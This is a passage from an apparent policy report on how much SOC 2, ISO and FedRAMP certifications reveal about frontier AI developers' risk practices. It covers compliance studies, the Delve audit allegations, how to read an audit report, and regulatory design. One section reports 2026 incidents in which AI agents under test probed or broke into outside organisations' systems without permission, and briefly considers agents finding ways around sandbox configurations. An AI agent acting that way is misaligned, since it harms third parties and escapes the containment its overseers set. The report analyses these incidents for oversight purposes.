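After these corrections, certification cut the time a facility spent out of compliance by nearly 8 percentage points, which Potoski and Prakash put at about 25 days a year. The uncorrected gap was about four days a year, with certified facilities out of compliance 11.4 percent of the time and the others 12.5 percent. One of those percentages looks wrong, because the paper also gives 11.4 percent as the average for the whole sample, which is impossible if the 96 percent of facilities without certificates averaged 12.5 percent.

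Most of the estimated benefit therefore comes from the statistical model. To separate the effect of certifying from the traits of the firms that certify, Potoski and Prakash assume that a facility's emissions affect its compliance only by influencing its decision to certify. They defend this assumption by saying that clean air rules mostly prescribe equipment and record-keeping, not emission quantities. They say the result holds without it, but the model then depends on an assumption about how the firms' unobserved traits are distributed. Several alternative models gave an effect in the same direction, so the direction deserves more confidence than the 25-day estimate.

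*Covenants with weak swords* (2005), by the same researchers, studied more than 3,000 facilities and found that certified ones reduced their emissions more than the others, after allowing for earlier emissions, earlier compliance and selection into certification.

### Certificates that changed little

Nemati and colleagues list several studies that found no link between ISO 14001 and environmental performance, and they suspect that the average effect hides differences between facilities. In the published version of their work, *The ISO 14001 Standard and Firms' Environmental Performance* (2019), they studied American makers of transport equipment using a method that lets the effect vary with how much a facility pollutes. They concluded that encouraging certification might be an effective government strategy for large firms.

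Firms also differ in how seriously they take the standard. *Substantive versus Symbolic Implementation of ISO 14001*, a study of Greek companies, attributes many of the disappointing results to firms that keep the standard separate from their business practices. It cites a 2011 study by Aravind and Christmann, which compared certified facilities with uncertified ones and measured how well the certified facilities had implemented the standard. As a group, certified facilities did not perform better than uncertified ones by a statistically significant margin. Only those that implemented the standard well performed better.

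All of these facilities held the same certificate, so a buyer who saw only the certificate couldn't have told the two groups apart. The result doesn't prove that good implementation caused the better performance, because a well-managed plant will probably both implement a standard well and pollute less.

In *Quality Management and Job Quality*, Levine and Toffel (2010) studied adoption of ISO 9001, the quality-management standard, in a sample of nearly 1,000 California companies. To deal with selection, they estimated each company's likelihood of adopting the standard from its characteristics, then matched adopters with similar companies that had not adopted it. Adopters were much more likely to survive, and those that survived had faster growth in sales, jobs and average pay.

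Matching can only account for what researchers can observe. A company may seek ISO 9001 because a large customer has made it a condition of a contract, and the contract would then produce the growth even if the company works no differently. Levine and Toffel found less benefit for safety. Injury rates fell slightly at adopters, but the total cost of injuries did not. Since ISO 9001 isn't a safety standard, this doesn't mean it failed, but it does suggest that officials shouldn't expect a better-managed company to become safer in ways its certificate doesn't address.

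### Security tools in hospitals

These environmental and quality studies do not directly address security. *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (Angst, Block and colleagues, 2017) comes closer. It followed more than 5,000 American hospitals from 2005 to 2013, counted how many of about ten security technologies each had installed, such as firewalls, encryption and fingerprint scanners, and matched these counts to public reports of data breaches. The study tests purchases rather than certification, but federal law already required hospitals to have a baseline of security, and hospitals had a lot of freedom in how deeply they built the tools into daily work.

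The researchers expected hospitals with more tools to have fewer breaches, but they found no such direct effect across the whole sample. They then used a model that sorts hospitals into two hidden groups by how their likelihood of a breach changed over the nine years, with traits such as size and ownership helping to predict the group. Having more tools was associated with fewer breaches over time in the group they call substantive adopters, but the tools did not help the symbolic adopters. Symbolic adopters tended to be smaller, older, for-profit hospitals in smaller chains.

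Angst and colleagues never observed whether staff used the tools properly. They inferred it from the breaches and took the label "symbolic" from theory. A hospital could be put in the symbolic group because its network had weaknesses that no tool on the list would fix, or because its records attracted thieves. The finding fits the theory of decoupling but can't independently confirm it.

The study's 938 breaches are hospital-years, so a hospital counts once for each year in which it had a breach, and a breach at a chain counts for all of the chain's hospitals. The researchers justify counting chains this way by noting that more than three-quarters of the hospitals used a shared index of patients. Still, 202 of the 938 fall in 2006, compared with 9 in 2005 and 37 in 2007, which suggests that incidents at a few large chains account for many of them.

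Even counted this way, hospitals had a breach in only about 2 percent of hospital-years, and such low rates make the effect of security certificates hard to study. If SOC 2 or ISO/IEC 27001 halved a 2 percent yearly risk, researchers would have to follow roughly 2,300 certified firms and 2,300 similar uncertified ones for a year to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. Certification could also raise the number of known breaches while lowering the true number, because a company with good logs notices intrusions that a careless one misses.

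No such study is possible for frontier developers because there are too few of them. METR's comparison of published safety policies covered twelve companies. An official who wants to know whether certification has changed a developer's behaviour has to reason from the conditions that mattered in other industries and then examine the company's internal practices.

### When certification did change behaviour

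Inspection is the condition with the best support. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, used data on American industrial facilities from 1993 to 2003 to study when companies that had promised to police themselves followed through. Companies were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched both them and their competitors, and when the companies had made the promise without an explicit threat of sanctions. Those with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through.

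These firms had all made the same kind of promise, so comparing them avoids part of the selection problem. Some of it remains because regulators don't choose at random which firms to inspect.

An earlier paper by the same two researchers, quoted in Government Executive's *Assessing the New Regulatory Regime* (2008), examined a US Environmental Protection Agency self-policing programme. On average, facilities that joined had fewer abnormal releases of toxic pollution, and regulators then scrutinised them less. Both effects were clear at facilities with clean records, but the researchers found no evidence of either at those with problematic records. Regulators seem to have eased scrutiny only where it was safe. If they eased it for every certified firm, they would remove the surveillance that made the promises effective.

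Potoski and Prakash's results suggest the opposite about past records. They estimated a benefit of 6.5 points among facilities with perfect records and 7.7 points in the full sample, so certification apparently helped the weaker facilities more, though the margin of error on these estimates is much larger than the gap between them. ISO 14001 also uses an outside auditor, while the agency's programme relied on what facilities disclosed about themselves. Potoski and Prakash think outside audits discourage deliberate evasion, but they say they aren't claiming that ISO 14001 would still work if government regulation were weaker.

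Frontier developers mostly lack the inspection that these studies point to. The Illinois audits don't start until 2028, and developers themselves choose the embedded evaluators, who come closest to a steady outside presence. Short and Toffel's other finding is more encouraging, because a dozen developers published safety policies before SB 53 took effect. They may take these more seriously than policies written to satisfy a statute. The duties are so new that no developer has much of a track record on severe risks.

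Customers can also do some of the checking. Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, found that ISO-certified firms in China chose how far to comply depending on what their customers wanted, whether customers monitored them, what sanctions they expected from customers, and what they were able to do. Two firms with the same certificate could behave differently if only one sold to a buyer who visited the factory.

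For frontier developers, this condition holds mainly for the protection of customer data. Buyers have much less reason to ask whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, because most of the victims would not be parties to the contract, and some buyers would prefer a model that refused less. Customer pressure will therefore do little to encourage capability tests unless a large buyer, such as a government, requires them as a condition of purchase. *Substantive versus Symbolic Implementation of ISO 14001* argues that outside pressure influences how deeply a company adopts the standard, but that the relationship may not be linear.

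The Gujarat trial showed that auditors' incentives matter, but price also affects how informative a certificate is. When Potoski and Prakash wrote, an ISO 14001 certificate cost from $25,000 to over $100,000 per facility, and they treat this expense as one sign that members take on real work. A firm that planned to ignore the standard might not think the certificate worth the price. But for a developer at SB 53's revenue threshold of $500 million, $100,000 is 0.02 percent of a year's revenue, and a certificate may help it win contracts worth far more. Developers would buy one whether or not they took the standard seriously, so having it is weak evidence that they do.

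The theory behind the hospital study is more favourable to frontier developers. Angst and colleagues argue that organisations with spare resources, and with regulators and the press watching them, have less room for symbolic adoption. Leading developers have money and plenty of press attention, but few journalists follow a company's access reviews, and money doesn't shorten the time a new practice takes to settle. In the hospitals, the benefits of substantive adoption took time to appear. Controls on logins and code changes can settle because they stay much the same from year to year, but tests for dangerous capabilities change with each generation of models, so staff may still be learning one set when the next arrives.

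### Signs inside a company

Boiral (2007) studied nine ISO 14001-certified organisations from the inside and found a gap between what managers said about the system and what people did. Each organisation had adapted the standard to its own aims and constraints. Anyone looking for checklist compliance should therefore interview the people who do the work as well as the compliance manager, and compare both accounts with the records.

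A full year's log with no lapses deserves attention, because people who follow a manual procedure thousands of times make mistakes. Suppose engineers must get approval before each change to live code, make 2,000 changes a year and forget the approval 2 percent of the time. The company should have about 40 lapses on file. An auditor who samples 25 changes has a 60 percent chance of finding none, so a clean result in a SOC 2 report is unremarkable. The innocent explanation for a full log with no lapses is that software blocks any change without an approval, which an engineer can demonstrate in a minute by trying to make an unapproved change.

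The reviewer should also check when records were created. Many companies update their policies in the weeks before an audit, which is fine, but records of events should be made around the time of the events. If the minutes of four quarterly risk meetings all have file-creation times in the week before the auditor arrived, somebody probably wrote them from memory or made them up. The reviewer should ask for the time the computer system recorded, because anyone can type a date at the top of a page.

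Other signs call for judgement, because each has a harmless explanation as well.

| Where to look | Sign of checklist compliance | Harmless explanation | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access reviews | Managers approve hundreds of accounts in minutes and remove none | Software already closes accounts when people leave | The number of accounts that each review removed |
| Corrective actions | Staff close every finding by rewriting a policy | The policy itself was the fault | A change to a system, with its date |
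| Security alarms | Staff dismiss every alarm as false | Someone set the alarm too sensitively | One alarm, followed from start to finish |
| Control owners | The named owner can only repeat the policy's wording | The owner took over last week | A demonstration on the owner's own screen |
| Model release reviews | Test results arrive after managers have fixed the launch date, and never change it | The model falls far below every threshold | Drafts and messages from before the decision |
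| Capability thresholds | The company raises a threshold shortly before a model would cross it | New evidence shows a lower risk | The dated reasoning, and the name of whoever approved it |

SOC 2 and ISO auditors don't normally examine the duties in the last two rows, so an embedded evaluator is better placed to see these signs. A release review that has delayed or changed at least one launch is reassuring, just as an access review that removes accounts is. A release review that has approved every model isn't proof of a problem, particularly at a company that has released only a few.

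An overseer with enough access can also test a control directly by planting a fault. A reviewer might have someone create an account without approval and count the days until the company notices. For model weights, the reviewer could alter a saved copy on an isolated machine and see whether anyone investigates the mismatched fingerprint. To test a misuse monitor, the reviewer could send the model a request that the monitor should flag, then check whether it raised an alarm and whether a person acted on it. A senior security manager has to agree to these tests beforehand so that nobody mistakes them for an attack, and the staff who run the control must not know the date.

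## Reading a clean report without being misled

Most buyers and officials can't plant a fault in a developer's systems or watch its managers at work. They have a document, usually a long SOC 2 report or a short ISO certificate, and perhaps an hour to read it. Before opening it, they should write down the question they want answered. They can learn a lot from a SOC 2 report about whether the company will keep a department's files private, but almost nothing about whether its model could help someone make a pathogen, even if the auditor's opinion is clean.

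### Check who signed it

The reader should check the auditor first, because the report is only as reliable as the auditor's work. A CPA firm signs the opinion at the front of a SOC 2 report. The reader can look up the firm with the state board that licenses it, or in CPAverify, a free database that draws on most boards' records. Many firms' latest peer review reports are also public. For an ISO certificate, the reader can check the name of the accreditation body and search IAF CertSearch. For FedRAMP, the reader can search the programme's own marketplace.

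These searches take a few minutes and catch forgeries, but they miss licensed firms that sign reports after doing little work, a problem accountants argued about for much of 2026.

Dozens of software vendors sell tools that prepare companies for SOC 2 examinations. The tools can be useful because they let an auditor pull evidence straight from a client's systems instead of collecting screenshots. But in February, Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* reported that some vendors promise results in weeks or even hours and steer clients to accounting firms in their own networks, which are often small and sometimes have overseas operations. Terry O'Brien, a director at Schellman, said that any five reports from such a firm would be identical apart from the client's logo.

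The accountants who raised the alarm work for firms that lose business to cheap reports, and the vendors answer that they make SOC 2 more accessible and efficient. Still, the AICPA took the complaint seriously enough to issue an alert in May, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026). In it, the AICPA told peer reviewers that looking at a single SOC 2 file is often not enough. When a firm's timelines look unreasonable, the reviewer should pick several engagements, often about five, from different partners and compare the reports with one another and with the previous year's.

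If a firm's risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical across clients, the firm has not designed its work around each client. The peer reviewer will probably class the engagements as "nonconforming", meaning that the firm did not follow professional standards in all material respects. This can put a deficiency in the firm's peer review report, and the firm may have to let an outsider review its finished work. The AICPA's staff planned to start contacting the leaders of scheduled reviews on 1 June.

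The AICPA has therefore accepted that some firms rely too heavily on these tools. It has not said how many reports are affected, and the Journal of Accountancy article names no firm. A clean peer review from before the alert deserves less weight, because the reviewer may have looked at only one SOC 2 file.

### The allegations against Delve

The best-known accusation, still unproven, concerns Delve, a start-up that sells compliance software. In late December 2025, someone anonymously emailed several hundred of Delve's clients, claiming that the company had exposed their audit reports and that the reports were fraudulent. DeepDelver (2026) made the case publicly in *Delve* in March 2026. DeepDelver is the pseudonym of someone who worked for a client and pooled notes with people at other clients.

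DeepDelver alleges that Delve wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions before clients supplied their evidence, and that audit firms then signed the results with little or no checking. Clients allegedly received ready-made minutes of board meetings that never took place. DeepDelver's evidence comes from 575 files linked to a spreadsheet that Delve left open to the public: 81 ISO/IEC 27001 forms and 494 SOC 2 reports, 259 of them Type 2.

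The most widely repeated figure is misleading. DeepDelver counted 493 files that contain a particular sentence about security software on staff devices, but *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* (Chio, 2026) describes 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports as nearly identical. Honest audit firms also reuse standard wording, so a shared sentence doesn't show that two reports are copies. Chio runs a company that sells tools for checking vendors, and he notes that the allegations remain unproven.

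The Type 2 reports are harder to explain away. According to DeepDelver, all 259 state that the auditor could not test the same four controls because nothing had happened to trigger them. The reports record no security incidents, significant changes in key staff or departing customers at any client. The fourth control was cyber insurance, which a company either has or doesn't have, yet every report gives the absence of incidents as the reason for not testing it. Every report also omits the same word from the same sentence.

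If each of the 259 clients independently had a 1 percent chance of changing someone in a key role during its three-month audit period, the chance that none did would be about 7 percent. With a 10 percent chance each, it would be about one in 700 billion. Young companies change their senior staff often, so the wording almost certainly came from a template and not from 259 separate examinations. This doesn't establish who wrote the template or whether anyone intended to deceive. The files were also drafts, which an auditor could in principle have corrected before signing.

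Delve denies the allegations. Its chief executive, Karun Kaushik, told clients in December that their reports were valid, but acknowledged that a document linking to draft reports had been public. He later said that the posts mix "fabricated claims, cherry-picked screenshots, and data taken out of context", according to The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper. Inc. reports that Delve attributes the similarities to standard industry templates. Templates could explain the repeated sentence about security software, but they are a weaker explanation for 259 identical reasons for not testing.

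According to a timeline from Infinity Compliance, Delve also argues that it "never signed an audit report" and only connects customers with independent auditors, much as a company that makes tax software is not an accountant. In April, Delve said its own investigation had found a breach by a malicious actor posing as a customer. It also parted ways with its backer, the start-up accelerator Y Combinator. Kaushik apologised for operational gaps during rapid growth and offered customers new auditors and free repeat audits, but he did not admit fraud.

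Some clients have left Delve, which shows lost confidence but does not prove the charge. A reporter at Gazetteer SF, a San Francisco news site, contacted all 11 clients named in the post, and none of the handful who answered stood by the company. As of November 2026, no regulator, court or state accountancy board appears to have publicly confirmed an investigation or made a finding.

Delve's named clients include Lovable, Bland and Cluely, start-ups that build products with AI. There is no evidence that any frontier developer used Delve. The case is relevant to them only because it suggests that a reader can learn little from how a SOC 2 report looks. If the allegations are true, hundreds of companies had reports with the right sections in the right order, and many of their customers accepted them.

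Some buyers noticed problems. DeepDelver recalls that quite a few large companies never looked at the report from DeepDelver's employer, while others asked for the latest risk assessment and penetration test. The employer had never had a penetration test, and it lost several deals. Other buyers can make the same requests, which are useful because the underlying documents are harder to produce from a template than a summary is.

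IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) advises companies to check five to ten of their own controls at random and confirm that each has current evidence. A large customer could ask a vendor for the same check. If a fifth of the controls lacked evidence, a random check of five would find at least one gap 67 percent of the time, and a check of ten 89 percent of the time. IANS Research also suggests asking whether the auditor designed its own tests or received drafted conclusions from a software vendor, and whether the two have a business relationship.

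Government purchasing offices have an advantage because they receive reports from many vendors. Where their confidentiality terms allow, they could compare several reports from one audit firm, as the AICPA now asks peer reviewers to do.

### Read the rest in this order

A reader who is satisfied with the auditor can turn to the report's contents. Suppose a ministry is considering an AI developer's chat service for its staff, and the developer sends a SOC 2 Type 2 report with an unqualified opinion.

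1. **Scope.** The reader finds the system description, which the developer writes, and looks for the exact service that the ministry would buy. A report on the business version doesn't cover a government version that runs on separate servers. Most developers also rent computing power. Under the "carve-out" method, the auditor leaves the cloud supplier's controls out of the examination, and the ministry needs the supplier's own report to fill the hole. The description may also list controls that customers have to run themselves, such as closing the accounts of their own departing staff.

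2. **Period.** The reader notes the last day that the auditor examined, which can be months before the date of the signature. For a report that ended on 30 June and reached the ministry in November, the developer may offer a "bridge letter" stating that nothing important has changed since. The developer's management writes that letter and no auditor checks it. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* suggests asking about new infrastructure, new suppliers and changes in the security team. For an AI service, the ministry should also ask which models the developer has released since the period ended.

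3. **Criteria.** The opinion names the categories that the auditor applied. A ministry that plans to upload personal records will want confidentiality and privacy as well as security. If the developer describes the report as covering AI, the opinion should name the AI criteria. For an ISO certificate, the ministry has to ask for the statement of applicability.

4. **Exceptions.** An unqualified opinion can sit in front of pages of exceptions, so the reader has to go through the test results as well. The verbs matter. An auditor who "inspected" the settings or "reperformed" a calculation has seen evidence, while one who "inquired" has asked somebody. The Journal of Accountancy article warns that rushed reports may lean too heavily on inquiry. The reader should also mark every control that the auditor could not test because no relevant event took place. These entries carry no exception, so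 they are easy to mistake for passes.

5. **Omissions.** Finally, the reader goes back to the written question and looks for anything that bears on it. If the ministry asked about the security of unreleased model weights and the description mentions only the chat service, the report contains no answer. The reader should record that as "not examined". An optional last part of the report, usually headed "other information", needs particular care. The developer writes it, the auditor's opinion does not cover it, and a statement about responsible AI placed there has had no audit at all.

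The ministry should question a report with no exceptions, just as it would question a log with no lapses. Mondaq similarly argues that the absence of incidents across dozens of organisations should prompt curiosity.

A reader who does all this will know fairly well how far the report supports claims about customer data. Most of the questions in frontier oversight will be marked "not examined". The reader may still be tempted to give the developer some credit on those questions, on the theory that a company careful enough to pass these audits is probably careful about severe risks too.

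### How much a certificate should change a reader's mind

Even if that theory is right, it may justify only a little credit. The amount depends on how much more often careful developers hold a certificate than careless ones.

Suppose an official thinks a developer's frontier-risk practice is equally likely to be sound or unsound. Suppose also, using invented percentages, that 98 percent of developers with sound practice hold a certificate, and that 90 percent of those with unsound practice do too, because large customers demand it of everybody. Out of 200 developers, 100 of each kind, 188 would hold the certificate, and 98 of those would have sound practice. Seeing the certificate would therefore raise the official's estimate that the developer's practice is sound from 50 percent to about 52 percent.

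The official would learn more from a test that 80 percent of sound developers pass and only 20 percent of unsound ones do. An expert attempt to get dangerous biology help past a model's safeguards might come close to these rates. Of the same 200 developers, 80 sound ones and 20 unsound ones would pass, so a pass would raise the official's estimate that a developer is sound from 50 percent to 80 percent. The test would fail 20 percent of the sound developers, whereas the certificate missed only 2 percent of them. But how much a pass should change the estimate depends on the ratio between the two pass rates, which is 4 for the test and about 1.09 for the certificate.

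Collecting more certificates doesn't help much. If SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001 each had a ratio of 1.09 and were independent of one another, holding all three would raise the official's estimate to about 56 percent. It would take 17 independent certificates of this kind to match one pass on the test. But companies reuse the same controls and evidence for each, so the certificates overlap heavily and 56 percent is too high.

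A missing certificate is more informative in this example. Only 2 sound developers and 10 unsound ones would lack one, so the official's belief that a developer without one is sound should fall from 50 to about 17 percent. A buyer can therefore reasonably treat a missing SOC 2 report as a warning without treating a SOC 2 report as a recommendation. But a developer may have no certificate because it is new or sells nothing to businesses, which would weaken the warning.

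The official's starting belief matters too. Someone who starts at 10 percent would move to about 11 percent after seeing the certificate and to 31 percent after the test. Even a good test leaves a sceptic unconvinced, which is a reason to want several tests of different kinds.

These figures all concern frontier-risk practice, and the same report can be strong evidence about something else. Suppose 95 percent of companies that promptly close departing employees' accounts get a clean result for that control, and so do 40 percent of companies that don't. A clean result would then raise a reader's estimate that a company closes accounts promptly from 50 percent to about 70 percent. But if the auditor approves every company, both kinds of company pass at the same rate, and the reader learns nothing from a clean result. This is why checking the auditor comes first in the reading order.

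Nobody has measured what percentage of frontier developers with good or poor risk practice get a clean report. All four developers compared earlier (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI) claim SOC 2 reports, and if every developer has one, having one doesn't distinguish them. An official who thinks certificates deserve more credit should be able to say roughly how many developers with poor frontier-risk practice would fail to get one, and why. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor might turn some away for having no working process for assessing AI risk, but it is harder to see how a SOC 2 auditor would.

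### What the 2026 agent incidents reveal about the audits

In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing or training probed or got into outside organisations' systems without permission. Both companies held clean-sounding credentials at the time, so it is fair to ask whether their auditors missed something.

An incident is an audit failure only if the audit covered the environment where the agents ran, and the auditor tested the controls meant to contain them and passed those controls despite evidence that they didn't work. No public evidence shows that this happened. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's list of audited products names the internal environments where the company trains and evaluates models. The full system descriptions are confidential, though, so the audits may partly cover an evaluation cluster that shares login systems or networks with a product.

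A reader can also mistake the period a report covers. OpenAI's latest SOC 2 period ended on 30 June 2026, and its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, so the report would not have covered the attack even if the auditor had examined the right environment. A reader who saw the new report in the autumn could easily have assumed that it covered the summer's events.

Security audits also focus mostly on whether outsiders can get into a company's systems or take its customers' data, while in these incidents the company's own software harmed outsiders. Existing criteria could still have covered part of the problem. SOC 2 has a criterion on detecting configuration changes that open new weaknesses (CC7.1), and ISO/IEC 27001 has annex controls on separating networks and managing configurations. If evaluation environments had been in scope, an auditor could have picked 25 test runs and checked whether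 each was cut off from the internet as intended. That would catch any misconfigured environments among them, but it would take a hostile test to show whether a capable agent could find a way around a correct configuration.

On the public evidence, the incidents point to a gap in the audits' scope, not a failure of the audits. Defenders of the audits might say the incidents show neither, because nobody bought these audits to contain AI agents. That is a fair defense of the auditors, who examined what they were asked to examine, but a weaker defense of the companies, which chose the scope. The companies could have had auditors examine the networks, access rules and change records of the systems where the agents ran. As far as the public lists show, they had outsiders examine the products instead.

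This supports the capacity argument a little, since extending the scope would be cheap and would use familiar procedures, but it supports the false-assurance argument more. Companies share SOC 2 reports mainly with customers, and the organisations that the agents reached did not need to be customers of either company. Careful reading by customers would not have protected those organisations.

The AICPA's rules for system descriptions require a company to disclose significant incidents that resulted from controls that were badly designed or didn't work. A buyer who receives OpenAI's report for the period beginning in July 2026 should therefore check whether it mentions the Hugging Face incident. If it doesn't, OpenAI has probably treated the environment as outside the audited system or decided that the attack broke no commitment to its customers. Either reason would show the buyer how far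 the audit's scope reaches. But if the auditor knew that the incident belonged in the description and let the company leave it out, that would be a failure of the audit.

### What developers claim, and what officials have accepted

Developers describe their certificates more favorably than the auditors do. Anthropic tied its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to its commitment to AI safety, and Google Cloud said in the title of its announcement that its "commitment to responsible AI" was now certified. A certifier checks a management system and can't certify a commitment. EY CertifyPoint, for example, states on two of Google's other certificates that it gives no assurance about performance.

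Neither company's statement is false. Running an AI management system is a sign of some commitment, and Anthropic did not claim that the certifier had tested Claude for dangerous capabilities. But the statements can mislead because specialists associate "AI safety" with severe risk, while most buyers understand it more loosely, and readers apply "certified" to whatever noun follows it. A fairer announcement would be "An accredited body found that our management system for AI meets ISO/IEC 42001. It did not test our models for severe risks."

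Developers can be precise when precision helps a customer comply with a rule. For example, Anthropic tells government customers that FedRAMP doesn't certify AI models.

Public security pages, often called trust pages, should be read the same way as the "other information" in a SOC 2 report, because companies write these pages themselves. DeepDelver alleges that Delve's software gave new clients a complete page of security measures before they had done any work, and that more than half of the measures on the page of DeepDelver's employer never existed. Chio writes that at least one public company reportedly advertised its "SOC 2 Type II audited" status in filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission based on a Delve report. Investors would have had no easy way to check the audit behind that claim.

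There is no clear public case of a procurement rule, official or legislator treating a SOC 2 report, an ISO certificate or a FedRAMP authorization as evidence that a frontier model is safe from severe misuse. This weakens the strongest version of the false-assurance argument, the claim that officials have already substituted certificates for model tests. California, New York and Illinois all wrote separate duties for frontier developers, and none exempts developers that hold a certificate.

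The closest example concerns a different kind of AI risk. Colorado's AI Act, as the legislature passed it in 2024, dealt with discrimination by systems used for decisions such as hiring and lending, not with weapons or loss of control. It offered a defence to companies that found and fixed a violation and otherwise complied with a recognised risk-management framework, and it named ISO/IEC 42001 as one. A company could use its certificate to argue that it complied, but the certificate alone did not secure the defence. Still, a legislature that wanted a quick way to define reasonable care for frontier developers could copy the clause.

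In purchasing, a misunderstanding would matter most with FedRAMP. Its fast track for AI services set no conditions on what a model might help someone do, which was a sensible limit for a security programme. But a hurried official might later cite the FedRAMP approval on an agency's own approval form as evidence that someone had independently assessed the AI.

If an agency mistook a management certificate for evidence that a model had been tested, the public would rarely find out, because agencies seldom publish their vendor assessments. The lack of known cases is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Officials can check their own department's forms. If a form has one box for "independent AI assurance", officials will tick it for either an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate or a month of expert testing. The form could distinguish them by having one box for how the company manages AI and another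 for who tested the model and what they tried.

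## Writing frontier rules that build on existing audits

Anyone drafting a frontier AI rule has to decide how much credit developers get for the audits they already buy. The rule can ignore those audits, let frontier auditors use evidence from them for specified duties, presume that a certified developer complies, or add frontier requirements to an existing scheme. If the rule doesn't address reuse, auditors may still rely on earlier audits. An Illinois auditor, for example, must follow generally accepted auditing standards, which already let auditors use one another's work under certain conditions. Some reuse will therefore probably happen in Illinois, on terms that the auditor and the developer settle between them.

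### Four ways to treat an existing audit

If a rule ignores existing audits, the frontier auditor tests every control from scratch. Nobody has to judge whether an earlier auditor was competent, which is an advantage after the allegations against Delve. But the auditor repeats work, such as sampling accounts and looking for approvals that a SOC 2 auditor checked a few months earlier. If the budget is fixed, those hours come out of the time for reviewing capability tests. Signs of failure would include queues for auditors, like those that helped end the Pentagon's certification scheme, and frontier audit reports that deal mostly with logins. Two auditors might also reach opposite conclusions about the same control without either finding out.

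A rule that accepts existing audit evidence for named duties might read: "For the duty to secure unreleased model weights, the auditor may use tests from a SOC 2 Type 2 examination whose scope includes the systems that store those weights." Financial auditors already do this when a client outsources its payroll. They can use a SOC 1 report, a relative of SOC 2 that covers controls affecting a customer's accounts. The frontier auditor still signs the opinion and is responsible for it. The saving is modest because the auditor has to read the earlier work closely. The main risk is that an auditor short of time will apply that work too broadly, for example by treating a test of the customer database as evidence about a training cluster. An official could spot this by having someone repeat a few of the reused tests, or by noticing that auditors reuse more each year although the developer's audits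 haven't grown.

Treating a certificate as presumed proof of compliance saves the most work, because a certified developer skips the check unless somebody challenges it. European product law relies heavily on such presumptions. A manufacturer that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers, but no others. A frontier rule that presumed general compliance from ISO/IEC 42001 would lack that limit. It would also require the state to prove that a certified developer had fallen short, although the developer holds nearly all the evidence. Failures would tend to be discovered late, through an incident. Earlier warning signs would be certifiers who reject almost nobody and developers who stop commissioning other tests. A presumption does less harm for a duty like keeping unredacted documents for five years, because an official can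 check compliance by asking for a document.

Adding frontier requirements to an existing audit scheme saves the state the years it would take to build an institution, because the scheme already has assessors, contracts and paying customers. But the new requirements inherit the scheme's weaknesses, such as letting the company choose the scope. They also share a name that buyers already recognise, so a developer could pass the old part, postpone the new one and go on advertising the name. Officials could detect this by counting how many developers had completed the new part and how many had only the original credential.

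### RAND's three models

Rule-writers also have to decide who runs the regime. Mitch and colleagues used their case studies to design three hypothetical regimes for frontier developers. All three concern security, so they would protect models from theft and tampering but would not measure what a model could help someone do.

In the government-enforced model, Congress would turn the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, into a regulator. Developers would be sorted into tiers by the computing power they use for training. Those in the top tier, which would start at 10²⁶ operations, the threshold California uses, would face regular audits and penetration tests by government teams. A developer that failed an audit would get a corrective action plan, with perhaps 30 days to fix a critical failure and 90 for a moderate one. Penalties would start at about $100,000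 for gaps in documentation and reach $10 million or more for systemic failures, with further fines for each day the problem continued. RAND suggests capping the total at a share of revenue, such as 2 percent. For a developer with $500 million in revenue, that cap would be $10 million, so a penalty for systemic failures would already reach it and daily fines would add nothing.

The second model would extend FedRAMP to AI developers. Mitch and colleagues point out that several frontier models reach agencies through approved cloud services, which lets providers offer them without applying the full set of controls to their internal development environments. A developer would submit a security plan, hire an accredited assessor and receive an authorization for a set period, such as two years. It would have to scan for vulnerabilities, report incidents and be reassessed after a major model update.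 The requirements would rise with the sensitivity of the government data involved, up to Top Secret.

In the industry model, a consortium of developers would write the standards, accredit the auditors and publish a register of certified models. Joining would be voluntary, but members would have to accept the consortium's findings and could lose their certificates. The grid and payment-card schemes both depend on powers that come from government, according to RAND, and no AI consortium has such powers.

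RAND's summary rates each model and a fourth option, self-regulation supported by government advice. Its burden column scores how well each option minimises burden, so the table below reverses those scores to show how much burden each option imposes.

| Approach | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | High | High | High |
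| Authorization for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

RAND's ratings are reasoned judgements, and they aren't fully consistent. In its detailed comparison, RAND calls the burden of industry certification moderate. It gave federal authorization a medium rating partly because it worried that few developers would opt in. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all hold or are seeking FedRAMP approval, so coverage could be wider than RAND feared, although a developer could still settle for the lowest tier.

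RAND also expects government-led regimes to be more prone to a "checklist mentality", because companies that didn't write the rules feel less ownership of them. The studies of self-policing companies and the record of the payment-card scheme give some reason to doubt this. Industry involvement in drafting may well produce better standards, but it is a poor substitute for inspection.

### The AICPA and AIUC offering

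The accounting profession is already trying to extend its assurance work to AI. In *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, Bramwell (2026) reported in October that the AICPA had partnered with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that certifies and insures AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence, such as answering a customer and issuing a refund. The partners call the result the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. In its own announcement, to which Desai links, the AICPA presents it as an answer to urgent demand for AI assurance.

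The offering pairs a SOC 2 examination with certification to AIUC-1, a standard that AIUC launched in 2025. AIUC-1 covers a particular agent, not the company as a whole. According to Sensiba (2026), an accounting firm that audits against the standard, the auditor reviews the agent's live code, settings and logs while AIUC attacks it with thousands of hostile prompts. AIUC then issues the certificate and repeats its technical tests every quarter. A yearly audit could miss a fault that a model update introduced in the second month.

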